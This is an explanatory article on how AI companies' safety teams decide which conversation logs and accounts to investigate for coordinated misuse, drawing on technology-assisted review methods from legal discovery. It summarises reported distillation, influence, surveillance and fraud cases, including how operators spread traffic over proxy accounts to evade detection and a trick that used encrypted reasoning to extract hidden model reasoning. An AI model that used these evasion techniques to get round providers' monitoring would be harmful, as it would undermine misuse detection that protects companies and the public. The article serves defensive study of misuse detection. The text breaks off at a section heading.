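# Choosing which AI logs and accounts to read next in a search for coordinated misuse

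## What problem does a team face when it must choose which logs to read?

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), keep records of people's conversations with the models. Small teams inside these companies search the records for forbidden uses, such as fraud, hacking and propaganda. Sometimes a single conversation reveals the misuse. In other cases the misuse is spread across many accounts, and each conversation looks harmless on its own. *Coordinated misuse* means forbidden use of a model through several accounts that serve one operator or plan.

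A team looking for coordinated misuse cannot read every log, so it has to choose which ones to read. Lawyers face a similar choice when they search a company's emails for a lawsuit, and researchers have developed methods for them that use the results of earlier reading to choose what to read next. How well those methods work on AI logs is an open question.

### What a log holds

A deployment log is a company's record of how its customers use a model. It consists mainly of conversations, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) defines as series of messages between the user and the chatbot. The log also holds facts about the account and how it was used. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. OpenAI also collects metadata, meaning data about the use rather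 than its content, which includes the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser, the device and its identifiers, the time zone, and the dates and times of access. The company reserves the right to monitor content to prevent misuse. Separate agreements cover what business customers send through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the model, so an investigator may know much more about one account than about another.

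Suppose a marketing firm opens forty accounts and uses each one to ask a model for glowing customer reviews of the same vitamin pill. An *account* is the registered identity under which the AI company logs conversations. The *operator* is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts, here the marketing firm. An *item* is one unit that a reviewer reads and labels, such as a single conversation about the pill or, in a lawsuit, a single email.

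A *link* is evidence that two accounts may share an operator. Two of the forty might pay with the same card, start every request from the same template, or become active and inactive at the same minute. A *cluster* is a group of items or accounts that are more closely linked or more alike than would be expected by chance. The firm's accounts would probably form a cluster, but so would the accounts of two hundred students who copy an essay prompt from the same teacher. A cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misuse.

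An item is *relevant* if it matches what the reviewer is looking for, which here means that it is part of coordinated misuse. Relevance depends on more than the item's wording. A request for a cheerful review of the pill is relevant if it comes from one of the forty accounts, but an identical request from a satisfied customer is not. The reviewer may therefore have to look at other accounts before labelling the request.

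### Who reads the logs

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) and reasoning models, that flag accounts and conversations for trained staff to assess. Anthropic has a team of investigators for the more serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, their leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the actor was doing and how, identify the actor where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on workers who read ChatGPT users' prompts for a different purpose, to improve OpenAI's models.

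Safety readers are few partly by design. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models that took effect in June 2026, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A few approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic without human readers, gives reasons for such restraint. Users confide private and commercial matters to the model, and reading the conversations is repetitive and can be distressing.

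The team also faces far more messages than it could read. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. A person who read one message every second for an eight-hour day would get through 28,800, so reading each day's messages in June 2025 would have taken about 91,000 people. The service had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion by November 2026. The later figure comes from an OpenAI manager whose remarks appeared in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

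The company already has AI do much of the reading, and the first pass is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, which would come to less than $5,000 for ten million. But they treat Clio's clusters as leads that need checking, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone, because a cluster can contain innocent users. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and could take over more of the checking. Even so, a thorough investigation of one account, including its history and links, will always take more work than a quick look at one conversation, whether a person or a model does it. The team can therefore investigate only a limited number of accounts thoroughly and has to choose which ones.

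### Why the order of reading matters

Suppose a company logs 10 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000, or 100 a day, belongs to coordinated misuse. The share of all items that are relevant is the *prevalence*, here 0.001%. If a team read 500 conversations a day at random from the whole log, it would find one relevant conversation about every 200 days.

The company runs a classifier over all 10 million conversations. It catches 90 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The team therefore receives about 10,090 flags, of which 90 are real. If it reads 500 of them in random order, it can expect to find four or five relevant conversations.

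The team's *precision*, the share of the items selected for reading that prove relevant, is about 0.9%, because it selected 500 and found between four and five. Its *recall*, the share of all relevant items that it found, is about 4.5%, because there were 100 to find. Reading every flagged conversation would raise recall to no more than 90%, because the classifier missed ten of the relevant ones. Those ten may also not be kept for long. For the organisations its retention policy covers, Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

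The team can also use the labels it has given so far to rank what remains unread, which is called *relevance feedback*. In random order, the first relevant conversation turns up, on average, at about the 111th flag. Suppose the account behind it shares a payment card with several others, and those others produced thirty of the unread flags, twenty of which are relevant. If the team reads those thirty next, it will have found 21 relevant conversations after 141 readings. If it then goes back to random order for its remaining 359 readings, it can expect to find two or three more, for a total of 23 or 24.

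The table compares this result with some other changes the company might make. Each row after the second changes one thing about the classifier with random reading.

| Way of working | Flags | Relevant flags | Expected finds in 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier, random reading | none | none | 0.005 |
| Classifier, random reading | 10,090 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Classifier that misses nothing | 10,100 | 100 | 5.0 |
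| Classifier with a tenth of the false flags | 1,090 | 90 | 41 |
| One good link followed after the first find | 10,090 | 90 | 23 to 24 |
| One useless link followed after the first find | 10,090 | 90 | 4.2 |

Catching every relevant conversation would barely help, because the many false flags would remain. Reducing false flags would help much more, even more than the single good link does, so a company should do it if it can. It may not be able to, because a classifier that looks at one conversation at a time has little to go on when that conversation looks innocent. In one case that Tamkin and colleagues report, none of the individual conversations in a network of abusive accounts broke Anthropic's rules. The example's 90% catch rate is optimistic for misuse of that kind.

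Real classifiers also tend to make similar errors on similar conversations. The same researchers found that Anthropic's had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, ordinary programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, which the researchers counted among the likely misses. When a reviewer labels a few of the résumé requests as harmless, those labels are evidence about the rest. Relevance feedback can use them to move the whole group down the list, and it can move a suspicious group up in the same way.

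In the last row of the table, the team spends thirty readings following a link that leads nowhere. Had it spent those readings elsewhere, it would have found, on average, only about a quarter of one relevant conversation. When relevant conversations are this rare, the team loses little by following a useless link and gains many times more by following a useful one. That holds for one lead of modest size. A team that pursued every shared card and every similar prompt to the end could spend its whole day on useless links. It would also harm the innocent people whose conversations it read along the way, and the table doesn't count that harm.

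### Electronic discovery and the comparison with it

In a lawsuit, one side can often require the other to hand over relevant documents. Electronic discovery is the search for these among a party's electronic documents, especially its emails. *Bayes Linear Methods for Large-Scale Network Search* (Turner, Dimitrov and Fearnhead, 2018) uses it as a model case of searching for a few relevant items in a large set. The paper's example is Oracle's suit against Google over Google's use of parts of the Java programming language. A key part of Oracle's case rested on emails suggesting that Google had known more than people previously thought about the risk of infringing the licence. Finding such emails means searching a huge collection of mostly irrelevant messages, often under time pressure. Turner and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of hours and costs millions of dollars.

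Much of this applies to the safety team. The collection is far larger than anyone can read, only a small share is relevant, and having a qualified person read each document is expensive. Relevant documents also tend to have authors in common. If one email between two managers discusses the disputed licence, other emails between them, or between them and their colleagues, are more likely than average to discuss it too. Turner and colleagues represent the correspondents as a network in which each person is a point and a line joins any two who have exchanged at least one message. Relevant people tend to sit close together in this network, so a reviewer who finds one relevant email has reason to expect more among the unread emails of people nearby.

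The search involves three tasks. Before reading anything, the searcher estimates how likely each person and each message is to be relevant, and how much the relevance of one depends on that of another. After each reading, the searcher revises these estimates, then picks the next item, and repeats these two steps until time runs out. In tests on simulated data and emails from the energy company Enron, searches that used the network did substantially better than searches that ignored it. The method assumes that the person reading always labels an item correctly, which is more plausible for an email about a licence than for one of forty requests about a vitamin pill.

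Legal reviewers have a family of tools for the same purpose, called *technology-assisted review* (TAR), in which a learning program ranks or selects the documents that people read. In one form, continuous active learning, the program keeps sending the reviewer the highest-ranked unread documents and learns from each of the reviewer's decisions. Turner and colleagues apply their approach both to the courts and to intelligence agencies, where analysts collect far more messages than they can process before the information loses its value.

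The comparison is imperfect in two ways. An email has a sender and a receiver, but a conversation with a model has only one account, so the logs don't show which accounts are linked and the team has to infer this from other evidence. The user may also be trying to escape notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent attackers continuously test the company's safeguards and try to evade detection.

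## What does coordinated misuse look like across accounts?

Many of the largest cases that AI companies published in 2026 involve distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Some competitors secretly distil another company's models, against its terms, and spread their requests over thousands of accounts to avoid detection. Other published cases concern propaganda, surveillance and fraud, and some of these involved far fewer accounts, with sixteen in one case and three in another.

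### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

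DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic describes this combination only for DeepSeek, which made less than 1% of the exchanges across the three campaigns. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. If the two larger campaigns lacked DeepSeek's traits, a search for shared payment methods and coordinated timing would have found only the smallest campaign.

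In September Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July, to Alibaba, the technology company behind the Qwen models. Its September figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the electronics maker Xiaomi add up to about 190 million. That is twelve times the February total, but distillation may not have grown that much. The counts cover periods of different lengths, from 14 days for DeepSeek to three months for Alibaba, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation.

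In July, OpenAI faced a campaign to extract protected reasoning, which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's internal record of working through a task. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another to decrypt it into plain text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI is unsure whether they were all connected. It links only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, so one operator may have controlled far fewer than the 15,000 users who fitted the pattern.

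The next table shows the average number of requests per account, calculated from published counts. The figures for the OpenAI campaign come from Johnson and the rest from Anthropic.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
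| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 4 over both days, or 2 a day |

A team that ranked accounts by volume would put Alibaba's near the top and would probably never reach Moonshot's. Chatterji and colleagues' mid-2025 counts work out to nearly four messages a day for each weekly ChatGPT user, and the accounts in the July campaign averaged fewer. A few of those accounts may have been very busy, but volume alone would have been a poor guide to most of this network.

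Many of the accounts belong to resellers. These proxy services open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, then sell access to customers the AI company doesn't serve, including some in China. Anthropic found that one such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

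A single account can have many users. Anthropic investigated one that had been used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them wrote the application in about an hour. When a reviewer follows a link from one reseller's account to another, the same operator may control both, but the next conversation may still come from an unrelated customer.

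### Influence, surveillance and fraud

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, of unstated size, whose users promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. Most of the deception took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other publishers, some with the wrong author named.

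One user in this cluster wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and another designed the channel's logo. Their work for the same channel connects them, even if they shared no payment card or prompt template.

Two clusters that OpenAI banned earlier in the year probably originated in China, and the users of both wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. Users in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) asked for short comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. Those in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) posed as Americans from various backgrounds who objected to data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also mentions requests for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and for help polishing work reports. A work report may be the most useful evidence in an account, because someone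 who reports on a day's commenting probably has an employer or a client, whereas any citizen might want a comment about tariffs.

The smallest clusters in Anthropic's September report belong to surveillance agencies. Two units associated with Iranian security services used 16 accounts between them. They worked in different ways, but both built software that fed the same case-management system, which kept files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. A Chinese case involved three accounts, which Anthropic connects with a city's cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. Two of the three used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's real internet address. Many strangers can share an exit point, so this link would prove little if the accounts hadn't also been doing similar work. Anthropic groups the three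 under one label, but its evidence that a single operator directed them is weak.

The network that Anthropic labels GTG-15001 was a much larger fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users, totaling about 2.36 million messages. Customers paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to reassure doubtful customers on video calls.

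According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charging was visible inside any exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. That may be slightly too strong, because an attentive reader could have been suspicious of instructions that told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. But a legitimate companion app might give similar instructions to preserve the fiction, and its customers would know that they were talking to a machine. A reader would have had to look at how the studio advertised its apps to learn that these customers didn't know.

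### What one conversation would have shown

The table below compares the cases. The two rows marked "OpenAI" come from Johnson and OpenAI. The DeepSeek row comes from Anthropic's February disclosure, and the other rows come from its September report.

| Case | Accounts | What linked them | What started the inquiry | What one conversation would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | not stated | identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | not stated | a request to grade an answer, or to explain the reasoning behind one |
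| Alibaba | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | the same inserted prompt; common pools of accounts | not stated | an ordinary task, plus an order to write out all reasoning between tags |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | one proxy network | not stated | the everyday work of a Moonshot customer |
| Zhipu | 273 | rotation of one task among the accounts | not stated | a transcript of Claude's reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
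| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | proxy services | not stated | a replayed chat or coding session |
| July campaign, OpenAI | 15,000 suspicious users | a similar extraction pattern | low-level activity on 1 July | encrypted text and a request to write it out plainly |
| Russian influence campaign, OpenAI | "a cluster" | promotion of the same institute and channels | AI-generated posts on social media | a Russian request for an English comment, sometimes with orders to hide its origin |
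| Iranian surveillance units | 16 | software for the same central system | not stated | a programming job, such as a browser extension |
| Chinese security organs | 3 | similar work; a shared VPN exit point for two | not stated | in one case, a list of citizens to put under "control" |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | not stated | the studio's staff, companies and proxy | not stated | flirtation in a role-play app |

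In several of these cases, one conversation would have been enough to raise suspicion. Few honest users paste in encrypted reasoning and ask for a plain transcript, and a program that checks conversations one at a time could learn to recognise that request. Links between accounts would then help the team find the other accounts and judge how many people were behind them. In the Moonshot and dating-app cases, a single conversation would have given a reader almost no reason for suspicion, so the team would have needed links, or information from outside the logs, to begin investigating.

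Repetition across accounts can reveal misuse that a single conversation doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of people might reasonably write something like it. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

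Fraud against individuals can look just as innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which fraudsters spend a long time befriending a victim before taking their money. The fraudsters often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and made contact by replying to their social media posts about golf. A reviewer who saw a request for a friendly remark about golf would have no reason to investigate it.

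### From a first lead to a named operator

In the Russian case, OpenAI's investigators started from AI-generated posts on social media, which led them to a much broader operation. Much of the evidence that the ChatGPT conversations were relevant came from outside ChatGPT. The investigators examined the institute's website, traced its articles to their real authors and looked at the Telegram channels that the users had asked about.

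After the first lead, investigators look for further accounts, in what is roughly a manual version of relevance feedback. Anthropic searches metadata and irregular activity for accounts that belong to proxy networks. It tries to attribute the whole network to an organisation before it acts, so that it doesn't have to ban the accounts one by one. In a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic followed shared infrastructure from one group of accounts to a second, and it was still mapping a wider network when it published the case.

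Deciding that two accounts belong together is easier than deciding who owns them. In the dissident case, Anthropic had high confidence that both groups served the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients. A safety team can ban a cluster of accounts without identifying its owner.

Anthropic identified the three companies it named in February by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had also seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. The attributions are more credible because these kinds of evidence are partly independent, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't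 check them. OpenAI disclosed less. Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to add any "for security reasons".

The last step is enforcement, which companies can carry out on a very large scale. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, covers OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which appeared in November. The article reports that OpenAI bans whole networks at a time, with thousands of accounts banned in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and that the rate rose sharply over the summer.

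If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts in a week and a person needed fifteen minutes to examine each one, examining them all would take 2,500 hours, or more than sixty people working full time. Automated checks and links to known accounts therefore probably decide most of these bans, with people reading only a sample. A mistaken link could then get many users banned before anyone had read what they wrote.

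### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI publish investigations that succeeded. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers cannot estimate the prevalence of coordinated misuse or the investigators' recall from either company's published cases. Estimating prevalence would require counting the relevant accounts in a random sample of the logs, which nobody has done, and estimating recall would require knowing about the clusters that investigators missed.

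Selection also distorts what clusters appear to look like. For example, if 50 of 100 clusters share a payment card, and investigators catch 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, they will find 40 clusters with a shared card and 5 without. About nine in ten of the clusters they find will share a card, when the true figure is one in two. A ranking program trained on a company's past cases would reproduce this distortion, favouring the kind of cluster the company already knew how to find.

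Anthropic's September report comes closer to a count. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Unusually, the report includes the harmless results as well as the harmful ones. But Anthropic doesn't say how many efforts were worrying, and it selected the activity by affiliation, so the result doesn't apply to the logs as a whole.

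One company's logs may also hold only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used another provider's model to suggest replies to its human workers and an image model to make portraits. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises an advisory in which US agencies say that the companies distilling models sent requests directly to the AI developers, through cloud providers and through resellers. The agencies say DeepSeek's activity began no later than late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first public disclosure. It is unknown how much of that year passed before anyone noticed.

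The published cases also don't show whether relevance feedback would find such clusters faster. A test would order the same accounts in at least two ways, for example by classifier score alone and by a score updated after each reading, and compare what each had found after equal effort. Turner and colleagues ran such a test for network search. Anthropic's February disclosure and OpenAI's August report contain no such comparison on the logs of a deployed model. They also omit the details an outsider would need to reconstruct one, such as the order in which investigators opened the accounts, the number they examined and cleared, and the leads that came to nothing.

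## How does technology-assisted review choose the next document?

Before lawyers had learning programs, they searched large collections with keywords and could badly misjudge how much they had found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a corporate lawsuit in which the defence had just under 40,000 documents to search. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned these into queries for STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found at least 75% of the documents relevant to the request. Blair and Maron then checked 40 of the searches by sampling the documents they had not retrieved. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents.

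The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers looked for missed documents only in the parts of the collection where they expected many. The lawyers had little reason to be suspicious, since about 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and reading the results of a search does not reveal how many relevant documents it missed.

The searches failed mainly because nobody could guess all the words that relevant documents would use. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people involved in it, and perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The researchers had found five names for one device in the files, including "trap correction", "wire warp" and "Roman circle method", when they ran out of time after a 40-hour week. Requiring several words at once made the searches miss even more. If a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word,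 and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, a query that requires five words will find less than 3% of the relevant documents. Salton (1986) thought that weighting the search terms better might have improved the results.

Continuous active learning (CAL) chooses documents using words from the ones the reviewer has already labelled. If a relevant email mentions both "trap correction" and "wire warp", the program can start to favour other emails that mention only "wire warp", so the reviewer doesn't have to guess the second name.

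### The Auto TAR procedure

Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, developed the best-documented version of CAL, called Auto TAR. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out its steps:

1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document, the seed. This can be a real document or a written description of what the search is for.
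2. The program draws 100 random documents from the collection and provisionally labels them irrelevant.
3. It trains a classifier on the seed, the 100 random documents and everything that the reviewer has labelled so far.
4. It drops the 100 provisional labels and scores every unread document.
5. It sends the highest-scoring documents to the reviewer. The first batch contains one document.
6. The reviewer labels each document in the batch, and the program adds the labels to its training set.
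7. The program enlarges the batch by a tenth, rounded up, and goes back to step 2.

The batches therefore grow from 1 document to 10, one at a time, and then to 11, 13, 15, 17 and so on. A team that can read 500 items a day would finish 25 batches, totaling 497 items, on the first day, and the program would retrain before each batch.

The classifier in step 3 is a support vector machine. It represents each document by its words, and a word counts for more if it is frequent in that document and rare in the collection. Training gives each word a positive or negative weight, and the document's score is the weighted sum. A high score means the document resembles those labelled relevant, a strongly negative score means it resembles those labelled irrelevant, and a score near zero doesn't clearly favor either label.

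Starting from one known relevant document avoids a random search for the first, which would take about 1/*p* readings on average, where *p* is the prevalence, or 100,000 readings at a prevalence of 0.001%. The classifier also needs irrelevant examples, so the program treats random documents as irrelevant, which takes none of the reviewer's time. A few may be relevant, but the program draws a new set each round, so a bad draw does little lasting harm. Using 1,000 random documents instead of 100 seemed to make the results worse.

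The small early batches let the program learn quickly from its first labels. If the batch stayed at one document, the program would have to rescore the whole collection after every reading, which takes too long when there are millions of documents.

The content of the seed mattered little. On one task about financial transactions at Enron, the reviewer reached 75% recall after reading 2,400 documents when the seed came from a keyword search or was a random relevant document, and after reading 2,200 when it was the text of the legal request. A safety team could therefore start from a conversation in a known case or from a paragraph describing the misuse it suspects.

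### Likely documents or uncertain ones

CAL is a *greedy policy*, meaning it always picks the item that currently looks most likely to be relevant. Simple active learning trains its classifier on the documents whose scores are closest to zero, because the classifier can learn the most from those. When the team decides the classifier is good enough, they stop training it, and reviewers read the documents it ranks highest. Passive learning also trains first and reviews afterwards, but the program does not help choose the training documents, which are often a random sample.

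*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared all three methods on eight review tasks, four from an earlier research competition and four from real legal matters. A program simulated the reviewer, using labels people had given the same documents in earlier reviews. All three methods used the same classifier and batches of 1,000 documents. The table shows how many thousand documents the simulated reviewer had to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall.

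| Task | Documents in collection | Prevalence | CAL | Simple active, 2,000 training documents | Simple active, best training size | Passive, best training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 237 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 34 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 43 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 55 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 210 | 12 | 85 |
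| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 119 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 60 | 18 | 37 |

Over the eight tasks, CAL needed 75,000 readings and passive learning needed 365,000. Simple active learning came close to CAL, with 83,000, but only because the researchers picked the best training size for each task after seeing the results. A real team has to choose the size in advance. If a team using simple active learning had stopped training at 2,000 documents on every task, it would have needed 763,000 readings. CAL doesn't require this choice because training never stops.

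An earlier comparison by Lewis and Gale, summarised by Cormack and Grossman, found that training on documents the classifier is uncertain about works better when relevant documents are common, and training on those it rates as likely to be relevant works better when they are rare. When only one document in 400 is relevant, most of the uncertain documents will turn out to be irrelevant, so the reviewer gains no finds from reading them. If a document rated as likely is relevant, the reviewer has found one and the classifier learns more of the vocabulary that relevant documents use. If it is irrelevant, the classifier can correct its error by lowering the scores of similar documents.

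Greedy reading needs a good starting point. In a variant of the 2014 experiment, the researchers started CAL with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword search results. On task 203, the random sample contained only two relevant documents, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when CAL started from the keyword search. Auto TAR's single relevant seed was partly a response to that failure.

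### Later tests

The 2015 paper tested Auto TAR on more than 200 topics. On 103 of them, which were subject categories in a collection of 804,401 Reuters news stories, Auto TAR matched or beat the older version of CAL at virtually every level of recall. On another 50 topics, the researchers compared it with a team at the University of Waterloo whose members had spent an average of 2.1 hours per topic searching and judging by hand. On most of these, Auto TAR needed fewer readings than the team to reach the same recall.

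It failed badly on a few topics, mostly ones where it had trouble finding much beyond the seed. Some of these had very few relevant documents, which the human searchers had managed to find. Cormack and Grossman argue that a user would notice such a failure at once and could start again with another seed. That is true in a lawsuit, where the user usually knows that relevant documents exist. But a safety team that finds nothing beyond its first suspicious conversation may have a bad seed or may have found a lone user with no network.

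The US standards agency NIST runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search methods on shared collections. In its Total Recall track in 2015 and 2016, groups tried to find nearly all the relevant documents with as little reading as possible. A server gave the correct label for each document as soon as a system submitted it. Every group could use a free version of Auto TAR as a baseline, and some built their own systems on it. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that no system in either year consistently found more relevant documents with less effort than the baseline.

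One collection used in 2016 held 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics. The baseline's average recall was 94.5% at the point where it estimated that it had found a reasonable share of the relevant emails. Two commercial teams that combined software with human searching stopped at about 74%. The baseline did nearly as well on 800,000 tweets, reaching 92.7%, which is encouraging for a team searching short messages. But that result covers only four topics, and a reader could presumably recognise a relevant tweet from its text.

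Cormack and Grossman helped to run the track and, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, also built the baseline. They have patented versions of the method. Other groups had the chance to beat the baseline and none of them did, so the result is hard to attribute to the organisers' interest in the method, but only five groups took part in 2016.

A test in a live lawsuit supports the same conclusion. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues had ten Irish barristers search 169,000 documents from a failed insurance company, once with CAL and once with a leading commercial tool. The commercial tool filled 70% of its queue with top-ranked documents, 20% with documents that had middling scores, and 10% with random ones. CAL had higher precision on all ten groups of requests and cost 44% as much per relevant document. On the six groups for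 which the researchers could measure recall, CAL averaged 76% and the commercial tool 52%.

Cormack and Grossman also co-wrote this study. The two tools used different classifiers, so the mixed queue may not explain the whole gap. The case also settled before the barristers had finished some of the reviews. Still, using 30% of the readings on unlikely documents should produce some gain in recall, and this tool showed none.

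### Very large collections

CAL sends every relevant document it finds to a reviewer, so the work grows with the number of relevant documents. At TREC in 2015, the baseline consistently exceeded 90% recall after reviewers had read 2*R* + 1,000 documents, where *R* is the number of relevant ones. If it worked equally well on a log with 100 relevant conversations, the team would have to read 1,200 conversations. For the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the team would have to read more than 300 million.

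Ordinary CAL takes effort in proportion to the number of relevant documents. In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) consider this justified only for rare, high-stakes material, such as legal evidence or security threats, and offer a version called S-CAL for other cases. S-CAL starts like Auto TAR, but once the batches grow past a set size, the reviewer reads only a sample from each. A patent, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, gives the details. If a batch holds *B* documents and the reviewer reads *b* and finds *r* relevant, the program adds *r* × *B*/*b* to its running estimate of the number of relevant documents. For example, finding 12 in a sample of 30 from a batch of 1,000 adds 400.

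The program continues until it has worked through the whole collection, or a large random sample of it. It then uses the estimate to choose a cut-off score and labels everything above it as relevant. With samples of 30, a log of 10 million conversations would take about 126 batches and 3,400 readings. A log ten times as large would take only about 700 more readings.

S-CAL therefore suits campaigns with a huge number of similar requests but works poorly when relevant conversations are scarce. Suppose the log of 10 million contains only 100, and the reviewer finds one in a sample of 30 from a batch of 100,000. The estimate would rise by 3,333, when the true total is 100. If the reviewer found none, which is far more likely, the sample would give no sign of the few in the batch. Under the patent, the reviewer also reads whole batches until relevant documents begin to turn up, so sampling saves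 no reading until then. A classifier draws up S-CAL's final list and nobody reads it in full, so the list is a weak basis for banning people.

### When the seed shows only one kind

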